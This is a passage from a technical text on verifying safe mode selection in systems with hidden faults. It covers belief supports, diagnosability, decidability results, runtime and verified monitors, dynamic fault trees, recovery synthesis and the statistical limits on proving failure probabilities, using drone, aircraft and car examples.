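A support can also have no allowed mode even though each health state in it has a safe one. For example, a drone might be able to navigate home by satellite receiver or by camera, and have an alarm that shows one of the two has failed but not which. Returning by either one is safe only if the other has failed. If landing is unsafe too, the selector has no allowed mode. Unlike on the lake crossing, better diagnosis would solve the problem, because a signal that distinguished the two faults would leave one safe way home.

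### Diagnosability and the twin-plant test

Diagnosability means that the signals always reveal a fault with certainty after a limited delay. Sampath and colleagues (1995) gave the standard definition in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*. They model a system as an automaton in which some events, including the faults, are unobservable. A fault is diagnosable if there is a number $n$ such that, once $n$ events have followed the fault, no fault-free run could have produced the same observable events. They also describe a diagnoser, an automaton that tracks which states are possible and which faults may have occurred. Each diagnoser state is a belief support with fault labels, and the number of these states can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

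The twin-plant test checks diagnosability without building these sets. It runs two copies of the model, one that stays healthy and one that develops the fault, and follows them only as long as they give identical signals. If their signals can stay identical forever, no delay is long enough to reveal the fault. In a finite model, running forever means returning to an earlier pair of states, so the test only has to search for loops. A model with 20 states has at most 400 pairs to search but more than a million possible supports.

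The drone fails this test. Both copies start with a working sensor, and the sensor then fails in one of them. From then on, both copies can stay silent in every step, or both can raise an alarm in every step, since false alarms are possible. After three alarms in a row, the belief that the sensor has failed is above 0.999, but "works" is still in the support, and no sequence of signals can remove it.

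But the drone over land can be safe without such certainty, because landing is safe in both health states. For mode selection, the signals need to separate only those conditions that require different modes. *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada, 2003) gives engineers a way to check this. They specify which conditions the diagnosis must tell apart, and a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model, looks for two runs that produce identical signals but end in conditions that must be told apart. For the drone with two ways home, it would find one run with a failed camera and one with a failed receiver, both with the same alarm. Engineers can see from this pair what an additional signal would have to distinguish.

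Even if every pair of health states passes such a check, the selector may still have no allowed mode. Suppose there are three possible faults, A, B and C, and three modes. One mode is safe for only A and B, one for only B and C, and one for only A and C. Any two faults share a safe mode, but if the signals leave all three possible, no mode is safe for all of them. A proof about mode selection therefore has to check each full set of health states that the signals can leave possible.

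### What an algorithm can decide

A finite model has finitely many supports, so a program can always decide whether some selector satisfies "never", given enough time. Chatterjee and colleagues list the problem as EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of states, whatever the algorithm. If the true state were visible, the time would grow only polynomially. For example, ten components that each work or fail have 1,024 combined health states, but the number of possible supports has 309 digits. Most of these supports may never occur in practice, but the proof has to establish which ones can.

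The selector may also need an enormous memory. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with a family of models in which the system enters one of several hidden loops at random. The loop lengths are the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, and every position gives the same signal. Each loop has its own action, which is fatal at that loop's last position. A separate reset action is safe only at the last position of a loop. To stay safe, the selector counts its steps and picks the action of a loop whose length does not divide the count. When every length divides the count, only the reset is safe.

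With ten loops, the model has 131 states, and the selector has to count to 6,469,693,230. In nearly every step, the system returns to its visible starting state with probability one half, so it is extremely unlikely to run that long without returning, but a claim that the selector never chooses an unsafe mode still covers such a run.

Many models are easier than this worst case. Junges and colleagues start from the goal and repeatedly add supports from which a simple policy without memory can reach part of the region found so far. They use a solver for logical formulas to search for these policies. Every support the method adds is winning, but it may miss some that need policies with more memory. It can handle models with billions of supports. Their other method represents all the supports symbolically and checks them together. It finds the complete region but generally cannot handle that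 many supports.

Supports are not enough to calculate how likely harm is. In another example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a system has a real chance of entering a state where it stays safe forever, but it may instead enter one from which it can fail. Both states give the same signal, so the graph of supports merges them into one node with an exit to failure. A calculation on this graph wrongly makes failure look certain.

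Questions about likelihood require the beliefs themselves, of which there are infinitely many. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that if the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The result also covers approximate answers and problems where success only means avoiding certain states. They adapted an earlier result about probabilistic automata, machines that read a word and change state at random. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it accepts some word with a probability above the threshold. A planner that receives no useful signals faces the same problem, with a sequence of actions in place of the word.

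These results concern the search for a selector among all possible ones, but a certifier usually has a particular selector to assess. If that selector has a fixed, finite memory, it and the health model together form a finite Markov chain, and the probability of an unsafe selection can be found by solving linear equations. For the drone, this gives the earlier figure of 0.017 for a flight of unlimited length. A selector that compares a belief with a threshold may need unlimited memory, because the belief can take infinitely many values. The drone's selector does not need it, because the drone lands at the first alarm.

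A finite horizon also makes the search decidable. The drone can receive only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different sequences of signals in ten steps, so a program can try every choice of mode after each of them. With 100 possible signals there would be $10^{20}$ sequences, too many to list. The result also doesn't cover an eleventh step. This hardly matters for a delivery drone whose battery lasts ten steps, but it does matter for a probe on Titan, which has no such natural limit.

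Other researchers keep the unlimited horizon and restrict the model instead. *Revelations* (2024) studies systems that are certain to learn their true state eventually, and decides questions about them by analysing belief supports. For related systems, *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) gives an exponential-time algorithm for computing the highest probability of eventually observing a target state. It also notes that such questions remain undecidable for general POMDPs, even when only finite-memory policies are considered. A drone that is fully inspected after every flight would be closer to these systems than one that never returns to a workshop. *Complexity of Conditional Planning* removes the probabilities and looks for plans that always keep the system within a desired set of states.

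### Monitoring risk with a known model

Judging the signals received so far is easier than finding a policy for all possible signals. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) studies monitors that estimate the risk of the current situation, such as the probability of a crash within a given number of steps. It contrasts this with diagnosability, which concerns whether a fault has already occurred.

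In their main example, an aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The aircraft's perception software reports the vehicle's position as right, middle or left, with some error. The engineers do not know the probabilities of some of the vehicle's movements, so the model leaves those probabilities unspecified, and the monitor calculates the risk using whichever movements make it highest.

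Suppose the reports are "right", "middle" and "left", in that order. A monitor that tracks only the support must allow for a very dangerous state, with the vehicle in the middle position and the aircraft in the last zone before the runway. If the vehicle's choices are fixed in one particular way, the belief in that state is only about 0.0001. Requiring that this state never occur would rule out the landing, but limiting its probability to one in a thousand would not.

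With open choices, the monitor has to track a set of beliefs, one for each way the vehicle might have behaved. The highest risk occurs at a corner of this set, so the monitor needs to keep only the corners. But there can be exponentially many. Junges and colleagues construct models with $2n + 1$ states and $2^n$ corners, so a model with 41 states has about a million corners. The monitor cannot safely discard low-risk corners, because later signals may turn any of them into the one with the highest risk. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe. In one example, the monitor rounds a probability of one quarter to zero and then treats the next signal as impossible, although the system can produce it.

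Their alternative takes polynomial time. It makes one copy of the model for each signal received and arranges the copies in time order. Any run that produces a signal that differs from the one received goes back to the start. The last copy leads to "harm" or "no harm" according to the risk of each state. The highest probability of reaching "harm" is then the risk given the signals, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can compute it.

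The drone example shows why sending runs back to the start works. After one step, 0.0095 of the runs have a failed sensor and an alarm, 0.0198 have a working sensor and an alarm, and the remaining 0.9707 have no alarm and start again. Every run eventually produces an alarm, and the share with a failed sensor is 0.0095 / 0.0293, or about 0.32, which matches the belief update.

Junges and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 random signal sequences per model, with a limit of one second for each new risk estimate. The table shows how many sequences each method completed up to 500 signals:

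| Model | States | Tracking the corners | Copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
| Aircraft, two-state sensor | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
| Aircraft, two-state sensor, larger model | 41,820 | 0 | 11 |
| Refuelling robot, two-state sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 46 |
| Robot avoiding another with a hidden aim | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
| Robot avoiding another that is often out of view | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

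Tracking the corners worked on the largest model and almost always failed on the smallest. Its difficulty depends less on the total number of states than on how many states are consistent with the signals. Copying the model was more reliable, but it needs more memory as the sequence grows. With a different numerical solver, it completed all 50 sequences on the larger aircraft model but only 35 on the smallest model. In each test, the signals came from a simulation of the same model that the monitor used, so the results measure the methods' speed, not how well they would predict a real system's risk.

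### Verifying a monitor before deployment

Computing risks on board takes time and memory, and the software that does it is itself safety-critical. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) presents a method that does this computation in advance and produces a monitor. The monitor is a finite automaton, which moves between a fixed number of internal states as signals arrive and raises an alarm in some of them. It is correct if, for signal sequences up to a fixed length, it always raises an alarm when the risk is above one threshold and never does when the risk is below another. The two thresholds may be equal.

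In their small example, a car can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and its sensor cannot distinguish ice from being off the road. After the signals "dry, icy", the probability that the car is off the road is 1/10. After "dry, icy, icy", it is 13/22, or about 0.59. With an alarm threshold of 0.25 and at most three signals, a correct monitor raises an alarm exactly when the last two signals are "icy".

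Computing the risk of a single sequence is easy, but finding one that the monitor misjudges can be very hard. Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking whether a monitor is correct is coNP-complete. They construct an HMM from a logical formula so that each signal sequence assigns true or false to every variable, and the risk reaches one only if that assignment makes the formula true. A fast method for checking monitors would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, for which no fast general method is known.

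Their program treats the next signal as a choice and searches for choices that push the risk above the threshold without the monitor raising an alarm. It again sends non-matching runs back to the start. To build a monitor, they combine this search with the learning algorithm L\*, which queries whether particular sequences should raise an alarm and then proposes an automaton. The verifier accepts the automaton or returns a sequence that the automaton misclassifies, and the algorithm tries again. The algorithm learns by querying a known HMM and uses no data from real operation.

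Van der Maas and Junges compared this with a version that only tested each proposed monitor on up to 100,000 random sequences. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the tested monitor still missed alarms. The verified monitors missed none, and they were correct on as many as $10^{22}$ sequences. One such check, for a refuelling robot with 132 states, 72 possible signals and a limit of ten steps, took six seconds. For an aircraft model with 128 states and a monitor with 394 states, ruling out missed alarms took about 21 minutes. Checks also took much longer with more steps. For the icy road, which has only three states, one check took at most a second for 10 steps and about 21 minutes for 25. Van der Maas and Junges name unlimited or very long sequences as future work.

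In their terms, a missed alarm is a dangerous signal sequence without an alarm, not a failure without an alarm. For the drone, which lands at the first alarm, silence in the first step means a risk of 0.0005, far below the threshold of 0.1. A correct monitor must therefore stay silent, even when the sensor has failed. Verification would confirm that the drone lands exactly when its belief exceeds 0.1, but the probability of an unsafe selection in the first step would still be 0.0005. That figure also depends on the HMM being right. If the detection rate in the field were 80 per cent instead of 95, the same verified monitor would have a first-step risk of 0.002.

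## Fault trees for wrong mode selection

The drone's first-step risk of 0.0005 comes from the sensor failing and the monitor missing the failure. The methods in the last two sections mostly look for such combinations by following a model forwards from its starting state. With a fault tree, engineers work backwards from the event they want to avoid, breaking it down into its causes until they reach failures whose probabilities they know.

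### Gates, basic events and cut sets

The unwanted event at the root of the tree is called the top event. For the drone, this is "the drone continues although its sensor has failed". The leaves are basic events, each with its own probability, and gates connect the leaves to the root. An AND gate fails if all its inputs fail, an OR gate fails if at least one does, and a voting gate fails if at least a set number do. A tree with only these gates is a Boolean formula drawn as a diagram, and *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk et al., 2022) calls it static.

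The drone's tree has one AND gate with two basic events below it, "sensor fails" (0.01) and "monitor misses the failure" (0.05). If the two are independent, the top event has probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

Suppose the landing command can also get lost on its way to the controller, with probability 0.001. The tree then needs an OR gate over "monitor misses the failure" and "command lost", and the AND gate joins this to "sensor fails". A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. This tree has two, {sensor fails, monitor misses} and {sensor fails, command lost}. Engineers look first for cut sets with only one member, because a single failure is then enough to cause an unsafe selection.

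Adding up the cut sets gives 0.0005 + 0.00001 = 0.00051, which counts the case where the monitor misses the failure and the command is lost twice. For the exact figure, programs split the calculation on one basic event $x$ at a time:

$$P(\text{top}) = P(x)\,P(\text{top} \mid x) + (1 - P(x))\,P(\text{top} \mid \text{not } x)$$

If $x$ is the sensor failure, the second term is zero, and the first is 0.01 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.999) = 0.0005095. For large trees, programs store these splits in a binary decision diagram, a graph that merges identical sub-cases.

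The same split shows how much each basic event matters. The Birnbaum index is the probability of the top event if the basic event happens, minus the probability of the top event if the basic event does not happen. In the original tree with two basic events, the index of the monitor's miss is 0.01, so each percentage point added to the miss rate raises the risk per step by 0.0001.

### When the failures depend on each other

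The multiplication is valid only if the monitor misses 5 per cent of the failures that occur in operation. Suppose engineers measured that rate in clear weather, but 60 per cent of sensor failures happen in fog, where the monitor misses half of them. The overall miss rate is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, and the top event has probability 0.0032, more than six times the original figure, even though the tree's structure and cut set are unchanged.

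A test campaign could easily overlook this. If only one in a hundred of the failures that engineers inject during testing occurs in fog, the measured miss rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0545, which looks like confirmation of the 5 per cent. In general, if a share $q$ of real failures happens in fog, the risk is

$$0.01 \times (0.05 + 0.45\,q)$$

which ranges from 0.0005 to 0.005.

Engineers who know about the fog can include it in the tree by splitting each basic event into a fog case and a clear-weather case. A sensor failure in fog has probability 0.006 and a miss rate of 0.5, and one in clear weather has probability 0.004 and a miss rate of 0.05. The two branches contribute 0.003 and 0.0002, which again add up to 0.0032.

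Fog is a common cause, a single condition that makes several failures more likely at once. Shared hardware can also be a common cause. If the sensor and the monitor share a power supply that fails with probability 0.0002 per step, its failure disables both. The shared supply therefore adds a one-event cut set, which raises the risk from 0.0005 to about 0.0007, even though the supply is fifty times less likely to fail than the sensor.

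### Order and spares

A static fault tree does not account for the order in which components fail. If the hardware of a drone's sensor monitor breaks before the sensor fails, the drone flies on with a failed sensor. If the sensor fails first, the monitor will probably raise an alarm and the drone will land, so a later monitor failure does no harm. An AND gate counts both orders as dangerous. When the two components have the same constant failure rate, each order is equally likely, so the tree gives twice the correct probability for the dangerous one.

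Dynamic fault trees add gates that represent the order of failures and the dependencies between them. A priority-AND gate fails only if all its inputs fail in order from left to right. A spare gate uses its first input until that fails, then the next, and so on. A hot spare fails at the same rate as the component in use, a warm spare fails at a lower rate, and a cold spare cannot fail until the system switches it on. A functional dependency makes several basic events occur when a trigger event occurs. Engineers use it to represent components that share a power supply.

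Because the order of events matters, a program usually has to translate a dynamic tree into a Markov model whose states record which events have happened and in what order. The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Basgöze and colleagues limit this growth by looking for independent sub-trees with dynamic gates. Their program solves each one as a small Markov model, replaces it with a single basic event of the same probability, and treats the rest as a static tree. The method relies on sub-trees that share no events, so it is less effective when a common cause affects the whole system.

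### Designs for a self-driving car

Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, used dynamic trees to compare designs for a car that must keep driving safely for a while after a component fails. They worked with BMW, but the designs and failure rates are illustrative and do not describe BMW's cars. In each design, software perceives the surroundings, plans a path and controls the actuators, such as the brakes. The designs differ in how they back up perception and planning:

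- Three identical paths run in parallel, and a voter removes any one that disagrees with the others.
- A nominal path plans a comfortable drive while a simpler safety path runs in hot standby. A checker compares the two, and the safety path takes over if the nominal plan leaves the safe range.
- A main path detects its own hardware faults and reports them to a switch, which then starts a fallback path from cold standby.

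A car running on its safety or fallback path is in a degraded mode, so the checker and the switch are mode selectors. The fault tree represents the switch as a priority-AND gate because a switch failure matters only if it happens before the main path fails.

Sensors and actuators fail at a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour. The computers that run the paths have permanent faults at $10^{-5}$ per hour and transient ones at $10^{-4}$. A safety mechanism detects between 60 and 99.9 per cent of these faults, depending on the safety level of the path, and can itself fail. Ghadhab and colleagues computed the mean time to failure and the probability of failure, and added measures for the degraded modes, such as how often the car fails without entering one first. The table gives probabilities for a lifetime of 10,000 hours:

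| Design | System fails | System fails or degrades | System degrades, then fails within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three paths and a voter | 1.6% | no degraded mode | no degraded mode |
| Nominal path, safety path run twice | 1.0% | 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Nominal path, safety path on one computer with extra error checks | 1.2% | 5.2% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Main path, fallback in cold standby | 1.0% | 1.6% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
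| Nominal and safety path on the same computer | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0 |

In the last design, the shared computer is a common cause of failure for the mode selector. When the computer fails, both paths fail, so the car never reaches its degraded mode and the safety path is useless.

In the designs with a working degraded mode, most failures happen without the car entering it first. For the design that runs its safety path twice, the probability of failing this way is 1.0 per cent, which equals the total failure probability to the precision given. Some of these failures involve parts with no backup. The four actuators must all work, and at a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour each, they contribute about 0.4 percentage points of risk that no mode selector can remove.

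The degraded modes are fairly safe for short periods. The car with a doubled safety path enters its degraded mode with a probability of about 4.2 per cent, so the figure of 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ implies about a one-in-a-million chance of failing in the following hour. The design with a cold fallback has almost the same chance, and its figure in the table is lower because it degrades less often.

Even the best designs fail about $10^{-6}$ times per hour on average, a hundred times the limit of $10^{-8}$ that Ghadhab and colleagues cite for the strictest automotive safety level. Since the failure rates are invented, this result can't be used to estimate how often real cars would fail. The ranking of designs also depends on these rates. Better fault detection, for instance, made little difference to the design with a cold fallback.

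The largest tree had 114 basic events and produced a Markov model with about 5.2 million states, which took 34 minutes to build. The program found the reliability of the same design to within 1 per cent in 12 seconds by exploring only 206,410 states and computing guaranteed upper and lower bounds.

### Recovery choices left open

In these trees, the designer decides in advance what happens after each failure. For instance, a standard spare gate claims its spares in a fixed order, which can waste a spare on a subsystem that no longer matters while another one needs it. If two memories fail at the same moment and both could use the same spare, the tree may not determine which gets it.

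Müller (2023), in *Synthesizing FDIR Recovery Strategies for Space Systems*, uses a program to choose how a system recovers from faults. (FDIR stands for fault detection, isolation and recovery.) The fault tree leaves open whether the system responds to each failure by assigning a spare to a particular subsystem, releasing a spare or doing nothing. The program converts the tree into a Markov automaton, which models both random failures and open choices, and computes the choices that maximise a measure such as the mean time to failure. It outputs them as a recovery automaton, a finite-state machine that receives fault events and issues recovery actions.

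If each assignment of spares counts as an operating mode, the recovery automaton is a mode selector. Once its choices are fixed, engineers can calculate the system's reliability from an ordinary Markov chain. But the strategy with the longest mean time to failure may not be the most reliable at avoiding unsafe modes, so the designer has to pick a measure that reflects the harm to be prevented.

### Monitors inside the tree

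The model so far assumes that the recovery automaton observes every failure immediately. To drop this assumption, Müller adds a MONITOR gate, which marks the events that the system can observe. The gate can have a delay, as with a watchdog that checks a component only at intervals. It also has a fault input, and once that input fails, the gate stops reporting events.

The recovery automaton may now have to act on a belief. Müller's program builds a belief Markov automaton, in which each state is a probability distribution over all fault-tree states that fit the observations so far. An observation removes the states that do not fit it and rescales the rest. Silence also changes the belief, because hidden failures become more likely as time passes. The program represents this as a silent event, after which the new belief in state $s$ is

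$$b'(s) = e^{-1}\,b(s) + (1 - e^{-1}) \sum_{r} b(r)\,\frac{\lambda(r, s)}{\lambda_b}$$

where $\lambda(r, s)$ is the rate of failures that lead from state $r$ to state $s$, and $\lambda_b$ is the average rate at which anything happens under the present belief. The factor $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, is the chance that nothing happens within the mean waiting time for an event.

In one of Müller's examples, a memory fails at a rate of 1 per time unit, and undetectable wear sets in at a rate of 5. Two spares are available, and the better one becomes less reliable once wear has set in. The system starts healthy, so after one silent event the belief is 36.8 per cent for no change, 52.7 per cent for wear and 10.5 per cent for a failed memory. The resulting recovery automaton selects the better spare if the memory fails early, but after a timeout of 0.3 time units without a signal, it selects the other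 spare for any later failure. By then, the probability that wear has set in is $1 - e^{-1.5}$, or about 78 per cent.

To keep the model finite, the program merges any two beliefs that differ by less than a chosen amount, so the strategy it finds is optimal only for the merged model.

The MONITOR gate also relies on assumptions that the drone's monitor does not satisfy. A working gate without a delay reports every failure it observes and never raises a false alarm, and the system always detects the gate's own failure. The drone's monitor misses one failure in twenty and gives no sign of it. Dividing sensor failures into a visible 95 per cent and an invisible 5 per cent would not represent this accurately, because the invisible failures would never be detected, whereas the drone's monitor may catch a missed failure in the next step.

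Another problem is that Müller's formula, as printed, uses the delay itself as the rate of observation, so a longer delay would make the monitor report sooner. The formula gives the right result for a delay of one time unit, the value used in his experiments.

### A shared spare and an unknown fault

Another of Müller's examples shows how a recovery automaton acts on an ambiguous signal. A system needs two units, M1 and M2, and has one spare that can replace either. M1 fails at a rate of 1 and M2 at a rate of 3. The only monitor covers the whole system, so it detects that a unit has failed but not which one.

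When the system fails, the belief that M2 is the cause is 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75, so replacing M2 gives the best chance of recovery. If the system is still down, M1 must be the cause, and the automaton releases the spare and uses it to replace M1. The system always recovers if nothing else fails, but the first choice is wrong in one case out of four.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens during the wrong attempt. A computer may be able to wait while the automaton tries the other repair. The drone in the previous section that had lost either its receiver or its camera might hit something before it could try again. The strict requirement left that drone with no allowed mode. Müller's method would still choose one, because it selects the best available mode without requiring it to be safe.

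More monitoring does not always improve the chance of recovery. In a third example, the system has two pairs of units, each with a main unit and a spare, and all four units fail at the same rate. When the system first fails, either main unit may be the cause, so the automaton switches both pairs to their spares. This always works, but one of the main units is still healthy. Suppose that a spare then fails, and that a delayed monitor has reported which main unit failed. If the failed spare and the failed main unit are in different pairs, switching the spare's pair back to its main unit restores the system. If they are in the same pair, no switch can restore it. The two cases are equally likely, so the chance of recovery is one half.

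Without the report, the automaton has no information about which pair to switch back, and the first attempt works with probability one quarter. If it fails, the automaton can try the other pair, which works in another quarter of all cases. The total probability of recovery is still one half, so the monitor's report saves time but does not make recovery more likely.

In a variation, an immediate monitor on one pair depends on a battery. While the monitor works, the automaton can identify which pair has failed and replaces only the faulty unit. After the battery fails, the automaton goes back to switching both pairs. It can make this change only because the model assumes that the automaton can detect the monitor's failure.

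### How far the method scales

Müller tested his program on 156 trees from published case studies, with a limit of 10 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. With every failure visible, the program found a recovery automaton for 21 trees when it treated each tree as a whole, and for 143 when it first divided the trees into independent modules. If components could also be repaired, the numbers fell to 6 without the division and 82 with it.

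He then varied how much the system could observe. In the table, a depth of 0 means that a monitor watches only the top event, and each further level adds monitors one step lower in the tree. In the columns with delay, the monitors at the deepest level report late and all others report at once. The table shows how many of the 156 trees the program solved:

| Depth of monitoring | No delay | With delay | Repair, no delay | Repair, with delay |
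|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 99 | 98 | 77 | 72 |
| 3 | 104 | 27 | 72 | 24 |
| 4 | 126 | 83 | 77 | 48 |
| 5 | 142 | 37 | 80 | 11 |

When only the top event was visible, the program solved few trees, and those were small or had no spares to choose between. This is partly because the program can treat a sub-tree as a separate module only if the system can observe enough of it. Otherwise, a signal from one part may carry information about another. In the shared-spare example, a single alarm concerns both units, so neither can be analysed alone.

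Additional monitors made the problem easier when they reported failures immediately, but delayed monitors often made it much harder, because the program has to keep track of failures that no monitor has yet reported. Müller advises against delayed monitors unless they are absolutely necessary for a model, and concludes that the partially observable version is not ready for use in real spacecraft development. This is a serious limitation for mode selection, which depends heavily on detection delays.

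### A learned monitor as a basic event

A basic event normally has either a fixed probability or a constant failure rate. This suits a hardware component that wears out or breaks at random. But when a neural network misses a sensor failure, it has computed the wrong answer for a particular input, and it will usually compute the same answer if it receives that input again.

This undermines the earlier calculations that assumed independent errors from step to step. If errors in fog were independent, the network would miss a failed sensor four steps in a row with a probability of $0.5^4$, or about 6 per cent. If the fog looks much the same in all four steps and the network repeats its error, the probability is close to 50 per cent.

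Copies of the network have the same weakness. Suppose three health monitors each give a wrong result with probability 0.01, and a voter follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of about 0.0003. If one error in ten is common to all three because they learned from the same data, that probability rises to about 0.0012. Ghadhab and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that function blocks such as perception contain no systematic faults, meaning errors in the design itself. Their results therefore cover random hardware failures but not the errors typical of learned components. Their method allows engineers to add dependent failures between blocks, but the engineers have to know that the dependency exists and estimate its probability.

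Dynamic trees offer some ways to make an error rate vary with conditions. Müller's trees include a gate that multiplies a component's failure rate after a trigger event, such as when one of two batteries fails and the other must carry the full load. Fog could be a trigger, but the gate can change only failure rates, not fixed probabilities such as the chance that a monitor misses a failure. Engineers would need separate branches for fog and clear weather, as in the drone's static tree, and similar branches for rain, glare, dust and any other condition that affects the network.

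A more cautious estimate uses the highest miss rate found in any condition. For the drone, this gives 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is an upper limit however often it is foggy. This limit is ten times the original estimate and still half the risk of flying with no monitor. It doesn't hold if the monitor does even worse in an untested condition. Engineers must also estimate each miss rate from a limited number of trials, which adds uncertainty.

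### Trees learned from failure records

Engineers usually build fault trees by hand, and industrial trees can have thousands of gates. *Fault Trees from Data* (Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga, 2019) presents an evolutionary algorithm that learns the trees from records of which basic events occurred and whether the whole system failed. The algorithm starts with two trees, one with a single AND gate over all basic events and one with a single OR gate over them. It then makes random changes, such as adding a gate, turning an AND into an OR, moving a basic event or exchanging branches between two trees. After each round it keeps the trees that classify the most records correctly. If engineers already know part of the structure, the algorithm can keep that part fixed and learn the rest.

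Linard and colleagues report an accuracy of over 99 per cent and say that the method can handle some noise in the records. But accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. The drone makes an unsafe selection in the first step of one flight in 2,000, so a tree whose top event never occurs would classify 99.95 per cent of first steps correctly. There is a 61 per cent chance that 1,000 such records contain no unsafe selection, in which case that useless tree would score 100 per cent.

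The records must also contain every basic event, including ones that the system cannot observe during operation. A drone's flight log shows whether the monitor raised an alarm, but someone has to inspect the sensor to find out whether it had failed. An earlier method, LIFT, also needs records of all the intermediate events between the basic events and the top event, but it tests statistically whether the relationships it finds are likely to be causal.

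Even a tree with the right structure can give the wrong probability. With enough inspected flights, an algorithm could learn that the drone makes an unsafe selection exactly when the sensor has failed and the monitor is silent. But the monitor is silent in about 97 per cent of first steps, almost always because the sensor works. Multiplying that 97 per cent by the sensor's failure probability gives 0.0097, about nineteen times the true risk. The basic event has to be "monitor misses a failure", and engineers have to estimate its probability only from cases in which the sensor had failed. If these cases include too little fog, the estimate will be too low.

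Linard and colleagues' algorithm learns only static fault trees. To learn dynamic trees, it would need time series that show the order of failures, which they leave to future work. With their current records, the algorithm could not distinguish a drone whose monitor broke before the sensor from one whose monitor broke after the drone had landed.

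## Guarantees when failure and detection probabilities are learned

In the drone example, the sensor fails with probability 0.01 per step and the monitor detects 95 per cent of failures. For a real drone, engineers must estimate these probabilities from bench tests, simulations or inspected flights. With more data they can prove a tighter bound on the risk, but no amount of data can prove that the drone never selects an unsafe mode.

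### Why data cannot supply a zero

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A selector that sometimes chooses "continue" can satisfy "never" only if the health model gives some events a probability of exactly zero.
2. No finite amount of data can show that a probability is exactly zero.
3. A proof of "never" therefore relies on zeros that engineers assumed when they chose the structure of the model.

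For the drone, that event is the monitor staying silent after the sensor has failed, because only then can silence remove "failed" from the belief support.

To see why the second premise holds, suppose the monitor detects every failure in $n$ trials. A perfect monitor would do this, but a monitor that misses each failure with probability $0.01/n$ would also do it at least 99 times out of 100. The trials therefore cannot show that the miss probability is zero, although a single missed failure would show that it is not.

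Engineers commonly estimate a probability by its observed frequency, which can lead to a valid proof of a false safety claim. Suppose they inject 300 sensor faults and the monitor detects them all. The learned probability of a miss is then zero. Whenever the monitor raises no alarm, the model concludes that the sensor works, and the proof that the system never selects an unsafe mode succeeds. But if the monitor's true miss rate is 0.5 per cent, there is still a 22 per cent chance that it detects all 300 faults and the false claim is proved.

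The alternative is Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number, often one, to every count before dividing. The learned probability of a miss becomes 1/302, or about 0.33 per cent. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) uses smoothing for this effect, to make every transition probability in the learned model positive. "Failed" therefore always stays in the support, and the proof fails, even after 300 million trials of a perfect monitor. With either method, whether "never" can be proved depends on the estimation rule and not on how good the monitor is.

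Smoothing is not always the cautious choice, because it also gives a failed sensor a small probability of repairing itself, which moves the belief towards "works" during a run of silence. Engineers who know that a broken sensor stays broken have good reason to set that probability to zero. They have equally good reason to set to zero the probability that a transmitter without power sends a signal. An assessor therefore has to check the list of excluded transitions and the reason for each. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a typical mistake. A Markov model of a program usually contains only the transitions its designer planned, so it leaves out errors such as an unexpected jump in the flow of control.

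### What 300 trials without a miss can show

If each trial independently produces a miss with probability $p$, then $n$ trials pass without one with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the bound $3/n$ comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 sensor-fault trials, the bound is 1 per cent, so a monitor with a miss rate above 1 per cent would pass all 300 trials less than one time in twenty. If the monitor missed one fault, the bound would rise to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6 per cent.

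If the sensor's failure probability is known to be 0.01 and the miss rate is at most 1 per cent, the drone's risk of an unsafe selection in the first step is at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The trials must also be independent and resemble real failures. Because a neural network tends to repeat its errors, 300 trials of the same fault in the same weather may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

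### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. To support the requirement with the $3/n$ bound, engineers would need three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one drone, or 340 years for 1,000 drones.

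In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a test would run before the first failure, given a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. It would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

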